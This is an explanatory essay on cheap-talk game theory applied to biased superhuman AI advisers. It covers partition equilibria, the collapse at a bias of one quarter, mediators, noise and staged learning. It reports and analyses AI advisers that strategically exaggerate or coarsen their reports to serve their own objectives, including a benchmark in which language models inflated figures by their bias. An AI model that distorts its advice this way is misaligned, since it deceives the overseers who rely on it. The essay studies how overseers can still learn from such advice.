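# Whether superhuman AI advisers' reports stay informative as their objectives diverge from their principals'

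## When is an adviser's report informative?

People often have to act on the word of someone who knows more than they do and would prefer a different outcome, as when a buyer listens to a seller or a minister to a general. Economists and game theorists study how much the less informed side can learn from the other's report, and the same question arises when the better-informed side is an AI system. Suppose a health official must decide what share of a research fund to commit to a drug programme. The model advising her has worked through every trial record and can judge the programme better than anyone else involved. She has to act on its figure, even though she could not redo the analysis with any amount of time. A defence official reading a model's assessment of a security plan is in the same position.

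Mathematics already has gaps in knowledge of this kind. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge was still working to absorb the proof's mathematics, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). A week later, Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he had released no paper explaining it in ordinary language. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes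 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

An AI's lead over humans in mathematics does not establish that it also leads in drug policy, where data are thin and outcomes take years to appear. The official's case therefore rests on an assumption that the proof only makes plausible. She also cannot check the AI's report as the mathematicians can with Lean, because no program can certify that a drug programme deserves half the fund.

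### The official's problem in small numbers

Suppose the right share of the fund for this programme is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the official thinks the four equally likely before she reads anything. The model is the *adviser*, which reports on the right share. The official is the *overseer*, who reads the report and decides; economists would call her the receiver or the principal. The right share is the *state*, the fact that matters for the decision and that only the adviser knows. The *report* is whatever the model puts on the screen.

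The adviser's *bias*, written *b*, is the distance between the decision the adviser wants and the one that is best for the overseer in the same state. "Wants" is shorthand for whatever objective the model's outputs serve, and whether a trained model has an objective stable enough for the word to apply is a separate question. Suppose *b* is 3/16 of the fund. When the right share is 1/4, the model's objective is best served if the overseer commits 7/16. The usual formal model sets each side's loss equal to the squared distance between the actual decision and that side's ideal one. If the state is ω and the overseer commits *a*, she loses (*a* − ω)² and the adviser loses (*a* − ω − *b*)².

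Bias is separate from the knowledge gap. A model might have far more information than the official and exactly the same objectives, or only slightly more information and very different objectives.

Her model's report is *cheap talk* because the model loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and nobody can verify it. In *Lecture 4*, an MIT course lecture, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes cheap talk from other kinds of communication by what each side can commit to. If the official bound herself in advance to pay out whatever figure the model reports, up to some ceiling, she would be delegating the decision. If the model's developers could bind it in advance to a published rule for which report goes with which state, the arrangement would be Bayesian persuasion. If some reports were possible only in some states (a model can produce a favourable trial result only where one exists), the report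 would contain verifiable information. Under cheap talk, the model sees the state and can then send any report, whatever the state is, and the official decides freely after reading it.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. Honest reporting to a trusting official is not an equilibrium, at least at a bias of 3/16, as Wolitzky shows with these same four values. When the right share is 0, an honest report leads to a decision of 0, which misses the model's target by 3/16, while a report of 1/4 would miss by only 1/16. There is an equilibrium in which the model reports only whether the programme deserves any money. The official commits 0 if the report is "nothing" and 1/2, the average of the three remaining values, if it is "something". When the right share is 0, the model's target is 3/16, which is nearer to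 0 than to 1/2, so the model does best to report "nothing". When the right share is higher, it does best to report "something".

*Babbling* is an equilibrium in which reports are unrelated to the state and the overseer ignores them. Suppose the model reports "commit three quarters" whatever the trial records show. The official's best response is to ignore the report and commit 3/8, the average of all four values. Because she ignores whatever it reports, the model gains nothing by reporting something else. Babbling is therefore an equilibrium whatever the size of the bias, even zero, so a pessimist about AI advice has to show that there is no informative equilibrium alongside it. None exists in Wolitzky's case of an adviser who wants a yes in every state and an overseer who can only answer yes or no. A model whose objective counted only approvals would be in that adviser's position.

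### Measuring what she learns

A report is *informative* if it changes the overseer's beliefs about the state and, through them, her decision. Two measures quantify how informative it is.

*Residual variance* is the overseer's expected squared error after she has heard the report, so lower is better. With squared losses her best decision is the average of the states that the report leaves open, and residual variance is then the spread that remains around that average:

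$$E[\mathrm{Var}(\omega \mid m)],$$

where *m* is the report. With no report at all, the official commits 3/8 and her expected squared error is 5/64, or about 0.078.

The residual variance matters to the adviser too. An overseer who reasons correctly is right on average, whatever the reports look like, so in equilibrium the adviser cannot raise her decisions on average. Its expected loss is the residual variance plus *b*², and *b*² is the same in every equilibrium. Wolitzky concludes that with quadratic losses both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium, however large the bias. If the overseer has stopped reading a biased model's reports, the model is doing badly by its own objective as well as by hers.

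*Normalised mutual information* runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use it in a benchmark that casts language models as biased advisers. They take the mutual information between the state and the decision that the report induces, and divide it by the entropy of the state, which is the amount there was to learn:

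$$\frac{I(\omega; a)}{H(\omega)}, \qquad I(\omega; a) = \sum_{\omega, a} p(\omega, a)\,\log \frac{p(\omega, a)}{p(\omega)\,p(a)}.$$

Their states can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so they first sort states and decisions into 20 equal bins. The official's problem needs no bins because it has only four states, all equally likely. Those states have two bits of entropy (two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the true one), and a report that narrows the four states to two gives her one bit, for a score of 0.5.

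The table applies both measures to six reports she might receive, assuming she knows how each report relates to the state. The examples are meant only to show how the measures behave, and half of them would not hold in equilibrium at a bias of 3/16.

| What the report separates | What she commits | Residual variance | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value from the others | 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
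| 0 and 1/4 from 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/8 or 5/8 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 0 from the rest | 0 or 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.41 |
| 0 and 1/2 from 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 or 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 3/4 from 1/4 and 1/2 | 3/8 either way | 0.078 | 0 |
| Nothing | 3/8 | 0.078 | 0 |

Two of the reports have a mutual information of 0.50, yet one leaves her with four times the squared error of the other. Mutual information measures how much a report narrows the set of possible values, but not how far apart the remaining values are. Residual variance is closer to what an official spending money cares about. Mutual information is more convenient for comparing experiments because its scale does not depend on the units of the state.

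The report that separates 0 and 3/4 from the middle values changes her beliefs a good deal, since she learns whether the programme is an extreme case or a middling one. But she commits 3/8 either way, so the report is uninformative by the definition above. (Mutual information would be 0.50 if computed from the words on the screen instead of from her decision.) The same words might be very useful to her if she were deciding whether to pay for another trial, so whether a report is informative depends on the decision she faces.

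### False reports and useless ones

Neither measure depends on whether the report is true. Suppose the model always reports the share that best serves its own objective, which is the right share plus 3/16. The screen shows 3/16, 7/16, 11/16 or 15/16, none of which is a possible right share, so every report is false. An official who knows the bias can subtract 3/16 and recover the state exactly, so the residual variance is 0 and the mutual information is 1. An official who takes the report at face value commits 3/16 too much every time, but her squared error of 0.035 is still less than half of what she would incur by ignoring the screen.

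Language models produce reports much like this. In the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the model sees the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and sends one short message. Under the basic instructions, the message was typically the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. A statistical decoder, fitted to pairs of reports and true states, stood in for the overseer. It removed the constant shift, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. How much a report conveys also depends on who reads it. When the researchers used a decoder that could not recover the value of a written number, the same messages looked almost like babbling.

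A report can be true and still be uninformative. "The right share lies somewhere between nothing and three quarters" is true in all four states, so the official learns nothing from it. She also learns nothing from "some patients will benefit" if she already took that for granted. Tests of honesty therefore don't measure informativeness. A model could pass every test for false statements while she learned nothing from it, and a test that penalised each of the inflated figures above would mark down a report from which she could learn everything.

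But the official can undo the inflation only if she knows the size of the shift, and only while the model's reports do not respond to her correction. Once the model's strategy adapts to her subtracting 3/16, adding 3/8 serves its objective better. She must then subtract 3/8, and the inflation has no natural stopping point. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, announcing the state plus the bias is not an equilibrium of the game the models were given, because it fully reveals the state.

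### What the pessimistic prediction assumes

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk grows coarser in equilibrium as the adviser's bias grows, until only babbling is left. The mathematics is secure, but whether it describes AI advisers depends on which of its assumptions hold for them. Five assumptions matter most. The failure of some would leave the official better off than the theory predicts, while the failure of others might leave her worse off.

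1. The bias is fixed and the overseer knows it. If the official cannot tell whether the model adds nothing or adds a quarter, a figure of 1/2 on the screen could mean 1/2 or 1/4, and no subtraction will settle which. It is also unclear that training leaves a model with a single stable objective that one number could describe.

2. Nobody can check anything in the report. An official who could pay a laboratory to rerun even one of the trials would be in a different position, because some false reports would then carry a risk of exposure.

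3. Only one question is at stake. Real officials compare programmes. A model whose objective favours more money for all of them may still have no reason to misreport which of two is better.

4. There is one adviser. She could put the same question to another model with a different bias and compare the answers, though models with similar training may well lean the same way.

5. The overseer reasons correctly. She knows how likely each state was beforehand, works out what each report implies given the adviser's strategy, and has every possible state in mind to begin with. People trust too much or too little, and either mistake costs accuracy that the report could have given them. The demand that she have every state in mind may be the hardest to meet when the adviser is superhuman. If the drug has a kind of side effect that no one has yet described, the official does not think it unlikely.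 She has not thought of it at all, and a report that leaves it out will not strike her as vague.

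## How does a difference in objectives limit what an adviser can report?

If all five assumptions hold, the official can calculate how much a biased model's report is worth to her. Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that costless talk has very different effects between people with common interests and people with opposed ones. According to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led to the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists studying biased advice still start from this model, usually in a simple version called the uniform-quadratic case.

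In that version the right share of the fund, ω, can be any number from 0 to 1, and the official thinks every value equally likely before she reads the report. Each side's loss is still the squared distance from its ideal decision. The bias *b* is positive, so the model's ideal commitment is always larger than hers.

When the possible shares were a quarter of the fund apart, honest reporting was an equilibrium at any bias up to 1/8. The smallest possible lie moved her decision by 1/4, which put it at least as far above the share the model preferred as honesty left it below. Wolitzky points out that, for any given bias, honest reporting stops being an equilibrium once the possible shares are close enough together. If the share can take any value, the model can shade its report by as little as it likes, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium however small the bias.

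### Why exact reports unravel

If the official could recover ω exactly from the screen, she would commit exactly ω. Suppose the model's bias is 0.12 and the right share, ω, is 0.40. The model's target is then 0.52, and it can get the official to commit 0.52 by sending what it would have sent if the right share had been 0.52. This works with any code that reveals ω exactly, so no agreed correction for the bias can make exact reports an equilibrium.

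In equilibrium, the official's possible decisions must be at least twice the bias, *b*, apart. Suppose reports can lead to a lower decision *a* and a higher decision *a*′. At some state *t*, both serve the model's objective equally well, so its target, *t* + *b*, lies halfway between them. In lower states *a* serves that objective better, and in higher states *a*′ does. When the official receives the report that leads to *a*, she therefore knows that the state is no higher than *t*, and she commits no more than *t*. Since *a* is at most *t*, the halfway point is at least *b* above *a*, and *a*′ is at least 2*b* above *a*. With a bias of 0.12, her possible decisions must be at least 0.24 apart.

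The states leading to any one decision therefore form an unbroken interval. The model's report shows which interval contains the right share, but not where in the interval it lies. This is a *partition equilibrium*, and every equilibrium of the game is of this kind, apart from differences in wording.

### Where the boundaries fall

Call the boundaries *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_N = 1. With every share equally likely, the official's best decision is the midpoint of whichever interval the model reports. At a boundary between two intervals the model must be indifferent between the two midpoints. If it strictly preferred the upper one, it would also prefer it in states just below the boundary, and would misreport them. Its target at the boundary therefore lies halfway between the midpoints:

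$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right).$$

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If two neighbouring intervals were equally long, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary between them, and a model that leans upwards would choose the higher report there. To remove that preference, the upper midpoint has to be 2*b* further from the boundary than the lower one. Each midpoint is half its interval's length from the boundary, so the upper interval has to be 4*b* longer.

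An official advised by a model that favours spending can therefore learn quite precisely how bad a bad programme is. A favourable report is less informative, because the model gives the same one for programmes of widely varying quality.

At a bias of 0.12, there is room for two intervals. The upper must be 0.48 longer than the lower and together they must fill the range, so the boundary between them is at 0.26. The official commits 0.13 if the model reports "low" and 0.63 if it reports "high". When the right share is 0.26, the model's target is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both commitments. When the right share is 0.20, the target is 0.32, and the model does better by reporting "low" (it misses by 0.19 instead of 0.31). When the right share is 0.30, the target is 0.42, and the model does better by reporting "high" (it misses by 0.21 instead of 0.29).

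An even split would not last, although it looks more natural. If the official took "low" to mean below one half, she would commit 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high", and the model would start reporting "high" at 0.38. Once she understood this, she would commit 0.19 or 0.69, and the model would lower its cut to 0.32. The next cut would be 0.29. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.26, where neither side has a reason to move.

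The same rule fixes how many intervals there can be. If there are *N* of them, their lengths add up to *N* times the first plus 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this total must equal 1. The first interval therefore has length

$$\frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N},$$

which is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. The largest *N* that passes this test is the finest report the bias allows, and every smaller number of intervals is also an equilibrium.

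### What the official learns

The right share falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and leaves her with a variance of ℓ²/12 when it does. Adding up ℓ³/12 over *N* intervals whose lengths rise in steps of 4*b* gives the residual variance:

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

*N* equal intervals would leave only the first term. The second is the extra cost of making them unequal, which the model's incentives require.

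The table shows the formula's results for the four biases that Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose for their benchmark of language models, and adds the case where the adviser's report conveys no information.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals | Boundaries | Residual variance | Share of original variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 16% |
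| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 100% |

Small disagreements lead to much larger errors. At a bias of 0.01, the two sides differ by one hundredth of the fund, but the official's typical error (the square root of the residual variance) is about 0.057, nearly six times as large. For small biases, the residual variance is close to *b*/3, whereas letting the model decide would give her a squared error of only *b*². Most of her loss therefore comes from information the model cannot credibly give her, rather than from the disagreement itself.

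The number of intervals can be a misleading measure of what the official learns, however, because it drops in jumps as the bias grows while the residual variance rises smoothly. At a bias *b* of 0.04, the lowest of the four intervals is only 0.01 wide, so the official loses little information when a slightly larger bias removes it. Going from *N* to *N* + 1 intervals lowers the residual variance exactly when 2*N*(*N* + 1)*b* is below 1, which is also the condition for an equilibrium with *N* + 1 intervals to exist.

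### The collapse at one quarter

Two intervals need 4*b* to be below 1. Once the bias reaches one quarter of the range, only babbling remains.

Suppose the official ignores reports and commits 1/2, but the right share is 0. The model's target is then *b*, its bias. If the model convinced her of the truth, she would commit 0, which is closer to its target than 1/2 only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the model does better if she stays uninformed, even when it knows the programme is worthless. Its target is higher still in every higher state, so there is no state in which it would gain by convincing her that the share is at the bottom of the range.

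The back-and-forth from the earlier example also ends differently at a bias of 0.30. If the official begins with an even split, the model's cut moves from 0.50 to 0.20 and then to 0.05. The next cut would be below zero, so the model reports "high" in every state and the official learns nothing about the state from the report.

Crossing the threshold changes little, because the reports are already nearly useless in practice just below it. At a bias of 0.24, an informative equilibrium still exists, with a cut at 0.02, but it leaves a residual variance of 0.0784 and so removes only 6% of the official's original uncertainty.

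### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including those below one quarter. At a bias of 0.01 there are seven equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven, and the table lists only the best. The prediction that advice grows coarser as objectives diverge therefore applies to the most a report can convey. Forecasting what a report will convey also requires a reason to expect the best equilibrium.

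The usual reason for selecting the equilibrium with the most intervals is that both sides would choose it. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under further assumptions that the uniform-quadratic case satisfies, this equilibrium is better for both sides than any other when compared before the adviser learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this reason compelling, because an adviser who already knows the state may prefer a worse equilibrium. For example, at a bias of 0.12, a model that knows the right share is 0.38 has a target of 0.50. An official who ignores the model commits exactly 0.50, while one who listens commits 0.63. This objection applies fully to the official's case, because a model has normally read the trial records before giving advice.

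Game theorists have standard tests for discarding implausible equilibria, most of which depend on what the overseer should infer from an unexpected message. These tests don't help with cheap talk, where sending a message does not itself affect anyone's payoff. The overseer can always read an unexpected message in the same way as an expected one, so the adviser gains nothing from sending it. Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 that some unused message is always available and that overseers should, under certain conditions, take it literally. His test is too strict for this setting because, as Chen and colleagues note, it rejects every equilibrium of the uniform-quadratic case whenever there is more than one.

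An equilibrium passes their own test, called "no incentive to separate", if the adviser with the worst news, the one in the lowest state, does at least as well as it would by convincing the overseer of the truth. In the uniform-quadratic case, this means the first interval can be no longer than 4*b*. If it is longer, the range has room for another interval, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. At a bias of 0.12 the limit is 0.48, so the equilibrium with a cut at 0.26 passes and babbling, whose single interval has length 1, fails.

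The intuition is that a model known to favour spending has no obvious motive to understate a programme's merits, so the official ought to believe it when it reports that the programme deserves nothing. Chen and colleagues support this with two small changes to the game. In one, there is some chance that the adviser always tells the truth and some chance that the overseer takes every message at face value. In the other, the adviser bears a small *lying cost*, a loss from a false report whatever the overseer then does. As either change shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium that remains in the limit passes the test, as long as higher states go with higher messages.

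The result depends on requiring messages to rise with the state. Without that requirement, in a version with finitely many states and messages, any equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can survive the small chance of honest and credulous players. Applying the result to a language model therefore requires assuming that the model uses larger numbers and warmer words for better programmes. This is a mild assumption about models trained on ordinary language, but it concerns how they use words and does not follow from their incentives.

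*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the example of a sales agent who must forecast demand for a manager who will set his quota. He prefers a slightly lower quota than she does. He files a formal report, which takes effort to falsify because the numbers have to agree with one another, and he can add a casual remark, which takes no effort to falsify. Kartik shows that whenever cheap talk has an informative equilibrium, even a tiny amount of effort needed to falsify the report eliminates babbling, in which the agent's messages convey no information. In the uniform-quadratic case, only the most informative equilibrium remains.

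When the penalty for distortion is small, every adviser files the same formal report, distorted as far as possible in the direction of their bias, and the remark carries all the information. Because nobody files a less distorted report, anyone who did would be identified as the adviser with the least to gain from distortion. The equilibrium therefore holds only if that adviser prefers his place in it to being identified, which is the test above. Kartik warns that identical formal reports do not show that little information is getting through.

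Learning may lead to the same outcome. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the adviser's message rises with the state and the principal's action rises with the message. Under a standard regularity condition, it shows that if each side keeps responding optimally to the other, they converge to a single informative outcome. The sequence of cuts from 0.50 to 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 is a small example of this process. Together these results make it reasonable to read the table as a forecast, at least where both sides take higher messages to mean higher states.

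### What changes when the exchange is longer or less reliable

The figure of one quarter is a fraction of the range over which the official is uncertain, not of the fund. If she already knew that the right share lay between 0.4 and 0.6, with all values in between equally likely, the collapse would occur at a bias of 0.05, a quarter of the range's width of 0.2.

The threshold also applies only to a single report that always arrives. Relaxing either condition lets some information through at larger biases.

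Krishna and Morgan's *The art of conversation* (2004) adds a meeting before the final report. Wolitzky works through a case with a bias of 0.10, where the best single report tells the official whether the right share is above or below 0.30 and leaves a residual variance of 0.0308. In the longer exchange, the model first reports whether the share is above or below 0.20. The two sides then run a lottery that neither can rig. For instance, they could each name a number at the same moment and let the last two digits of the total decide the outcome. When the share is above 0.20, the lottery determines whether the model reports again. If it succeeds, which it does with probability 5/9, the model reports whether the share is above or below 0.40. If it fails, the conversation stops and the official commits 0.60.

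If the model has observed that the share is exactly 0.20, its target is 0.30. Reporting "below" leads to a commitment of 0.10, a squared loss of 0.04. Reporting "above" leads to exactly 0.30 if the lottery succeeds and to 0.60, a squared loss of 0.09, if it fails. The lottery fails with probability 4/9, so the expected loss is also 0.04, and the two reports are equally good for the model, as they must be at the boundary between them. The risk of ending up with 0.60 keeps the model from exaggerating in the first round, and the official's residual variance falls to 0.0300.

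The improvement holds only if the conversation ends when the lottery fails. Both sides would then expect to gain from one more report, but an official who allowed it would remove the risk that made the first report believable. A model at 0.20 would then always report "above".

Krishna and Morgan's construction improves on a single report at almost every bias below 1/8. Another of their constructions works for biases from 1/8 up to 1/√8 (about 0.354), well past the point at which a single report conveys nothing. Nobody had found an informative conversation at a larger bias when Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues wrote *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), and Wolitzky still treated the question as open in a 2024 lecture.

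Unreliable delivery also helps, because silence may then mean only that a message was lost, so it counts less heavily against whoever was silent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which a player sends a message by carrier pigeon and the pigeon arrives only half the time.

When the bias is 0.30, a single report conveys nothing if delivery is reliable, but it can convey something if messages are sometimes lost. Suppose the model sends a message only when the right share is above 2/15 (about 0.133), and 7 in 52 messages are lost. An official who receives the message commits 0.567, the midpoint of the upper interval. If she receives nothing, either the share is low or the message was lost, so she weighs the two possibilities and commits 0.30. When the share is exactly at the cutoff, the model's target is 0.433, which is equally far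 from 0.30 and 0.567, so it does equally well whether or not it sends the message. If delivery were perfect, the official would commit only 0.067 on receiving nothing, and a model with a share just below the cutoff would send the message to avoid that. With the losses, the official's residual variance is 0.070, compared with 0.083 with no report.

Blume and colleagues show that at any bias between 1/4 and 1/2, any amount of noise short of total makes some informative equilibrium possible. A little noise nearly always helps at smaller biases too, though not by much. With a bias of 0.10, garbling one message in 126 lowers the residual variance from 37/1200 to 36/1200, the same improvement as the conversation with the lottery. An official could arrange such losses in software, provided that she could not tell a lost message from one the model never sent and that the model could not send a message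 twice.

A trustworthy mediator could add the noise instead. In Goltsman and colleagues' scheme, the adviser reports privately to a mediator, who makes a recommendation that the overseer is free to reject. A mediator who only relayed or censored reports would not help, because the adviser could do the same alone. The best mediator chooses at random between recommending a low decision and a higher one. Goltsman and colleagues prove that, for a bias *b* below 1/2, the smallest residual variance any mediator can achieve is *b*(1 − *b*)/3. Blume and colleagues achieve the same minimum with the right amount of noise, as in the example at 0.30.

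| Bias *b* | Best single report | Best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Up to a bias of 1/8, two rounds of conversation do as well as the best mediator. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator. Above 1/2, the mediator is useless too, and Goltsman and colleagues show that even an official who could bind herself to a rule in advance would do best to commit 1/2 whatever she heard. The mediator helps most at a bias of 1/4, where it removes 25% of her original variance while a single report removes none.

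### Beyond the uniform case

The general theorem does not require uniform uncertainty or squared-distance losses, both of which are rare in practice. It allows any smooth distribution of states. It assumes that each side has a single best decision in every state, that losses grow at an increasing rate with distance from that decision, and that both sides want higher decisions in higher states. It also assumes that the adviser's ideal decision exceeds the overseer's by at least some fixed amount in every state. Under these conditions, every equilibrium still sorts states into a finite number of intervals, and if *N* intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

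The claim that closer objectives mean better advice needs one more condition. Suppose a partition is built from the left by choosing the first boundary and letting the adviser's indifference fix each later one. Moving the first boundary to the right must always move all the later ones to the right. Sobel (2007) lists the consequences of this condition in *Cheap Talk*. There is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals, and both sides expect to do better with more intervals. As the bias grows, the greatest possible number of intervals falls, and both sides expect to do worse with any given number.

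The step of 4*b*, the threshold at one quarter and the figures in the tables apply to the uniform-quadratic case and would change with the distribution or the losses. The finite limit on the number of intervals depends on the bias keeping the same sign. Blume and colleagues cite Sidartha Gordon's proof that an adviser whose bias is downward in the lowest state and upward in the highest can sustain equilibria with infinitely many intervals. A model whose objective favoured giving too little to the worst programmes and too much to the best would be such an adviser.

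## Does it matter how much more the adviser knows?

In the formula, the number of intervals depends only on the bias as a fraction of the range over which the official is uncertain, not on how clever the adviser is. A model that found the right share in a second would therefore face the same incentives as one that took a year. The knowledge gap does affect the result, but the effect depends on whether the gap is wide because the official knows little or because the adviser knows the state very precisely.

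### A more ignorant overseer

Suppose the right share could be anywhere in a range of width *L*, with all values equally likely, while the bias *b* stays the same fraction of the fund. Measuring everything in units of *L* turns this into the earlier problem with a bias of *b*/*L*. There can be *N* intervals if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below *L*, and the residual variance is

$$\frac{L^2}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

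The table holds the bias at 0.01 of the fund and varies only how much the official knew beforehand.

| Width of her range | *b*/*L* | Most intervals | Typical error, no report | Typical error, best report | Share of variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 32% |
| 1/4 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.029 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.289 | 0.057 | 4% |

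An official who has narrowed the share to a range of 1/25 learns nothing from the model. If she knows nothing about the share, the model's report places it in one of seven intervals, which removes 96% of her variance. When the bias *b* is small compared with her range *L*, the residual variance is close to *bL*/3. Full information would be worth *L*²/12 to her, so she loses about 4*b*/*L* of that value. The less she knows beforehand, the smaller that fraction is.

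The principal's remaining error still grows in absolute terms as the knowledge gap widens. *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission* (Frug, 2014) uses a version with whole-number states. With ten states and a bias of one step, the best report reveals only whether the state is 1, 2 to 4, or 5 to 10. If the bias stays at one step while more states are added at the top, the report becomes less precise about high states. A wider knowledge gap therefore makes consulting the adviser more valuable, but it also makes the mistakes that remain afterward more harmful.

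The results above hold the bias fixed, but a more capable model might also have a larger one. If *b* grows in proportion to *L*, the number of intervals and the share of variance the report leaves unresolved stay the same at every level of capability, and the official's typical error grows in proportion to *L*. If *b* grows faster than *L*, it eventually reaches *L*/4, and the report then carries no information. To keep her error from growing, *b* would have to shrink roughly as 1/*L*. The theory takes the bias as given, so it can't be used to judge which of these is likely.

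### A less informed adviser

The official may learn more if she can limit how precisely the adviser knows the state. *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication* (Fischer and Stocken, 2001) shows that she learns most when the adviser's own information is imperfect, so a better-informed adviser does not always leave her better informed.

In the earlier case, with a bias of 0.1 and a share anywhere from 0 to 1, a perfectly informed model's best report leaves a residual variance of about 0.031. Suppose instead that the model can tell only which fifth of the range contains the right share. If it learns that the share is between 0.2 and 0.4, its best estimate is 0.3 and its target is 0.4. An honest report leads the official to commit 0.3, while reporting the next fifth up would lead her to commit 0.5. Both miss the target by 0.1, so the model has no reason to lie. The same is true in every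 other fifth. The official therefore learns which fifth the share is in, and her residual variance is 1/300, or about 0.0033, roughly a ninth of what the perfectly informed model leaves.

A perfectly informed model can benefit from exaggerating because it can choose when to do it. Reporting the next fifth up serves its objective when the share is 0.39 but not when it is 0.21. A model that cannot tell 0.39 from 0.21 has to make one choice for the whole interval, and on average exaggerating overshoots by too much to benefit it.

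The general condition follows from the same comparison. The model's target is *b* above the midpoint of the interval it has observed. It reports honestly if the next midpoint up is at least 2*b* away. The distance between neighbouring midpoints is half the combined length of the two intervals, so, as Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, states the condition, any two neighbouring intervals must have a combined length of at least 4*b*. For *N* equal intervals this means 2/*N* ≥ 4*b*, or

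$$N \le \frac{1}{2b}.$$

At a bias of 0.1 the limit is five. Unlike a perfectly informed adviser's intervals, these can all be the same length.

*Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) calls this *informational control*, in which the overseer restricts the precision of the adviser's information without learning its content. Wouter Dessein argued in 2002 that an overseer whose preferences are not too far from a perfectly informed expert's should delegate the decision instead of asking for advice. With informational control, asking for advice is better than delegating. At a bias of 0.1, the official loses 0.01 by delegating, three times the 1/300 she loses with the coarsened adviser.

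Coarsening does not extend the range of biases at which advice is possible, though. Wherever a boundary divides the range from 0 to 1 in two, the midpoints of the two parts are 1/2 apart. Honest reporting requires them to be at least 2*b* apart, so it fails once the bias exceeds 1/4, which is also where a perfectly informed adviser stops being informative. The difference between the two advisers is largest just below that point. At a bias of 0.24, the perfectly informed adviser leaves 94% of the original variance, while one that can tell only which half the share is in leaves 25%. Above 1/4 the coarsened adviser is useless, though a trustworthy mediator can still help.

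### Learning in stages

An overseer can do better still if the adviser learns in steps and has to report after each one. In Ivanov's 2015 scheme, the overseer orders a series of tests, each of which shows the adviser only whether the state is above some cutoff. The cutoff starts high and falls with each test. As soon as the adviser reports that the state is above the current cutoff, the overseer makes a final decision based on that report.

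Ivanov works through an example with a bias of 3/14 (about 0.214) and two tests, the first at 6/7 and the second at 3/7. If the adviser reports "above" on the first test, the decision is 13/14. If the adviser reports "below" and then "above", the decision is 9/14, and if both reports are "below", it is 3/14.

If the first test shows that the share is below 6/7, falsely reporting "above" would fix the decision at 13/14 whatever the second test showed, giving the adviser an expected squared loss of 1/7. Reporting honestly keeps the second test useful and reduces that loss to 3/49. After the second test, 13/14 is no longer available. If the share is between 3/7 and 6/7, honesty is the adviser's best remaining option. If the share is below 3/7, the adviser's target is 3/7, halfway between 3/14 and 9/14, so it again has no reason to lie. The official's residual variance is about 1/75, compared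 with 1/48 under the best single report from a coarsened adviser.

With more and more tests, she can learn the state as precisely as she likes if it is above 4*b*. If it is below 4*b*, she learns which of two intervals of length 2*b* it lies in. Her residual variance approaches (4/3)*b*³. The vague reports are now about the worst programmes, the reverse of Crawford and Sobel's pattern. Most of the gain comes early. At a bias of 3/14, an unlimited number of tests would lower the variance only from 1/75 to 1/76. The scheme requires 4*b* to be at most 1, so it stops working above a bias of 1/4, as the others do.

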